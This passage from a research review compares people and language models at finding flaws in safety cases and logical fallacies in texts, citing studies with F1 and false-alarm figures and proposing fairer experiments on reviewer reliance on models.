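The models also did not consistently notice which claims the authors had marked as unfinished. They usually found at least half of the duplicate labels, but not always all. Yu and colleagues knew about these faults, so they could have reported a detection rate for them. That rate would have covered the easiest part of the job, since a few lines of ordinary code can find every duplicate label without error.

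Yu and colleagues concluded that people still have to correct and complete the reviews, because the models reported problems that did not exist, missed real ones and often gave generic advice. The models' overall marks for the four cases were also of little use. Nearly all their averages fell between 2.5 and 3.75 on a five-point scale from perfect to totally flawed, but their marks for individual cases agreed little better than chance. Yu and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman, who reviewed earlier work on language models and assurance in 2025, found it was too early for a definite answer.

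These results are for four models released between May 2024 and May 2025, and current models are far more capable. A new experiment could plant errors in a safety case, as Litvak did in psychology papers, and give a current model the case and all its supporting documents. The case would also need sound passages that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

### Strict tests for 25 fallacies

A reviewer might want a model to name the fallacy and explain why it applies. Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, tested this on news and other texts about COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and a train derailment in Ohio. They wrote strict criteria for 25 fallacies to stop people from applying a label whenever a passage looked vaguely similar. A slippery slope, for instance, needs a starting event and a resulting event. The text must present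 both events as intentional, and the second as a more extreme version and an indirect result of the first.

Three people with training in linguistics labelled every clause in three documents separately, then agreed on the right answers. The team compared their first attempts with those answers, along with labels from two OpenAI models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the December 2024 version of o1:

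| | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Annotators' F1 | GPT-4o's F1 | o1's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fallacy? | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Which fallacy is it? | 0.47 to 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The 0.95 looks good only because fallacies were rare. The three documents had about 200 clauses and just 14 fallacies, so a program that labelled every clause as sound would have been right more than 90% of the time. o1 labelled three of the 14 fallacies correctly, and GPT-4o labelled one. Many of o1's false alarms seemed to come from single words. It tended to label a clause "scapegoat" if it contained the word "blame", and "ad hominem" if it contained an insult such as "charlatan", even when the clause failed the rest of the test for that fallacy.

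The models did better when the prompt defined each fallacy and listed its required elements, and when they had to identify those elements in the text. Adding examples didn't help. Working through the required elements helped the models much as step-by-step procedures helped Porter and Votta's reviewers.

With only 14 fallacies, a few lucky or unlucky answers would change the models' scores a lot. The annotators also had an advantage, because they were scored against answers they had agreed among themselves. Blodgett and colleagues deliberately chose fallacies that a reader can identify with little outside knowledge. For example, they narrowed their definition of the straw man because an annotator can't recognise a misrepresented position without knowing the real one. A reviewer of a safety argument, however, needs outside knowledge.

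### Do people with a model miss fewer flaws?

Kutepova and Al-Khatib (2025), in *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection*, compared people working alone with people using a chatbot, though on short everyday arguments. They made 20 sets of ten arguments, with seven fallacies and three sound arguments in each. Sixty students and recent graduates each judged one set without help. Another 20 people each judged one set in conversation with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, which could give hints on request but had instructions not to reveal whether an answer was right.

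The average F1 score was 0.76 for people working alone and 0.90 for people with the chatbot. The precision and recall published for each set also make it possible to work out the detection and false-alarm rates:

| | Alone | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacies that people detected | 72% | 94% |
| Sound arguments that people called fallacious | 46% | 37% |

People with the chatbot missed far fewer fallacies, but still objected to more than a third of the sound arguments. The difference in false alarms (82 of 180 judgements against 22 of 60) could easily be due to chance. Kutepova and Al-Khatib also report perfect precision for every type of fallacy, but only because those calculations included no sound arguments, so nobody could raise a false alarm.

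The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot caused the improvement. Kutepova and Al-Khatib required people in the chatbot group, but not the other group, to have a strong record on earlier tasks. People asked for a hint on only 22.5% of the arguments. The chatbot also prompted them to expand short explanations, which may have made them think harder regardless of its ability to identify fallacies.

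Kutepova and Al-Khatib ran ten models on the same arguments without people and concluded that people with a chatbot still did better. That conclusion seems to rest on two different ways of scoring. The models' scores appear to be averaged over fallacious and sound arguments, because two models got an F1 of 0.23, which is what a program would get under that method by always answering "no fallacy". The people's scores cover only the fallacies. Averaged the same way, the people's scores are about 0.62 without the chatbot and 0.80 with it, whereas GPT-3.5 alone got 0.82 and GPT-4o got 0.92.

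GPT-4o's 0.92 is also far higher than its 0.05 in the test by Blodgett and colleagues. Kutepova and Al-Khatib asked only whether a short, isolated argument contained a fallacy, and seven in ten of the arguments did. The fallacies came from educational material such as online quizzes and the sound arguments from a separate collection, so a model could have told them apart by style. Finding and naming a rare fallacy in a long document is much harder, and more like reviewing a safety case.

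A fair experiment would assign safety reviewers at random to work with or without a current model. It would also need to check whether reviewers who have a model look less carefully themselves, a danger that Yu and colleagues mention. Suppose a reviewer alone finds 30% of the flaws and a model finds 60%. If they work independently and the reviewer accepts all the model's correct objections, together they find

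$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 72\%.$$

A reviewer who only checks the model's list will find at most 60% of the flaws. The reviewer could avoid this limit by reading the argument and writing down their own objections before seeing the model's list.
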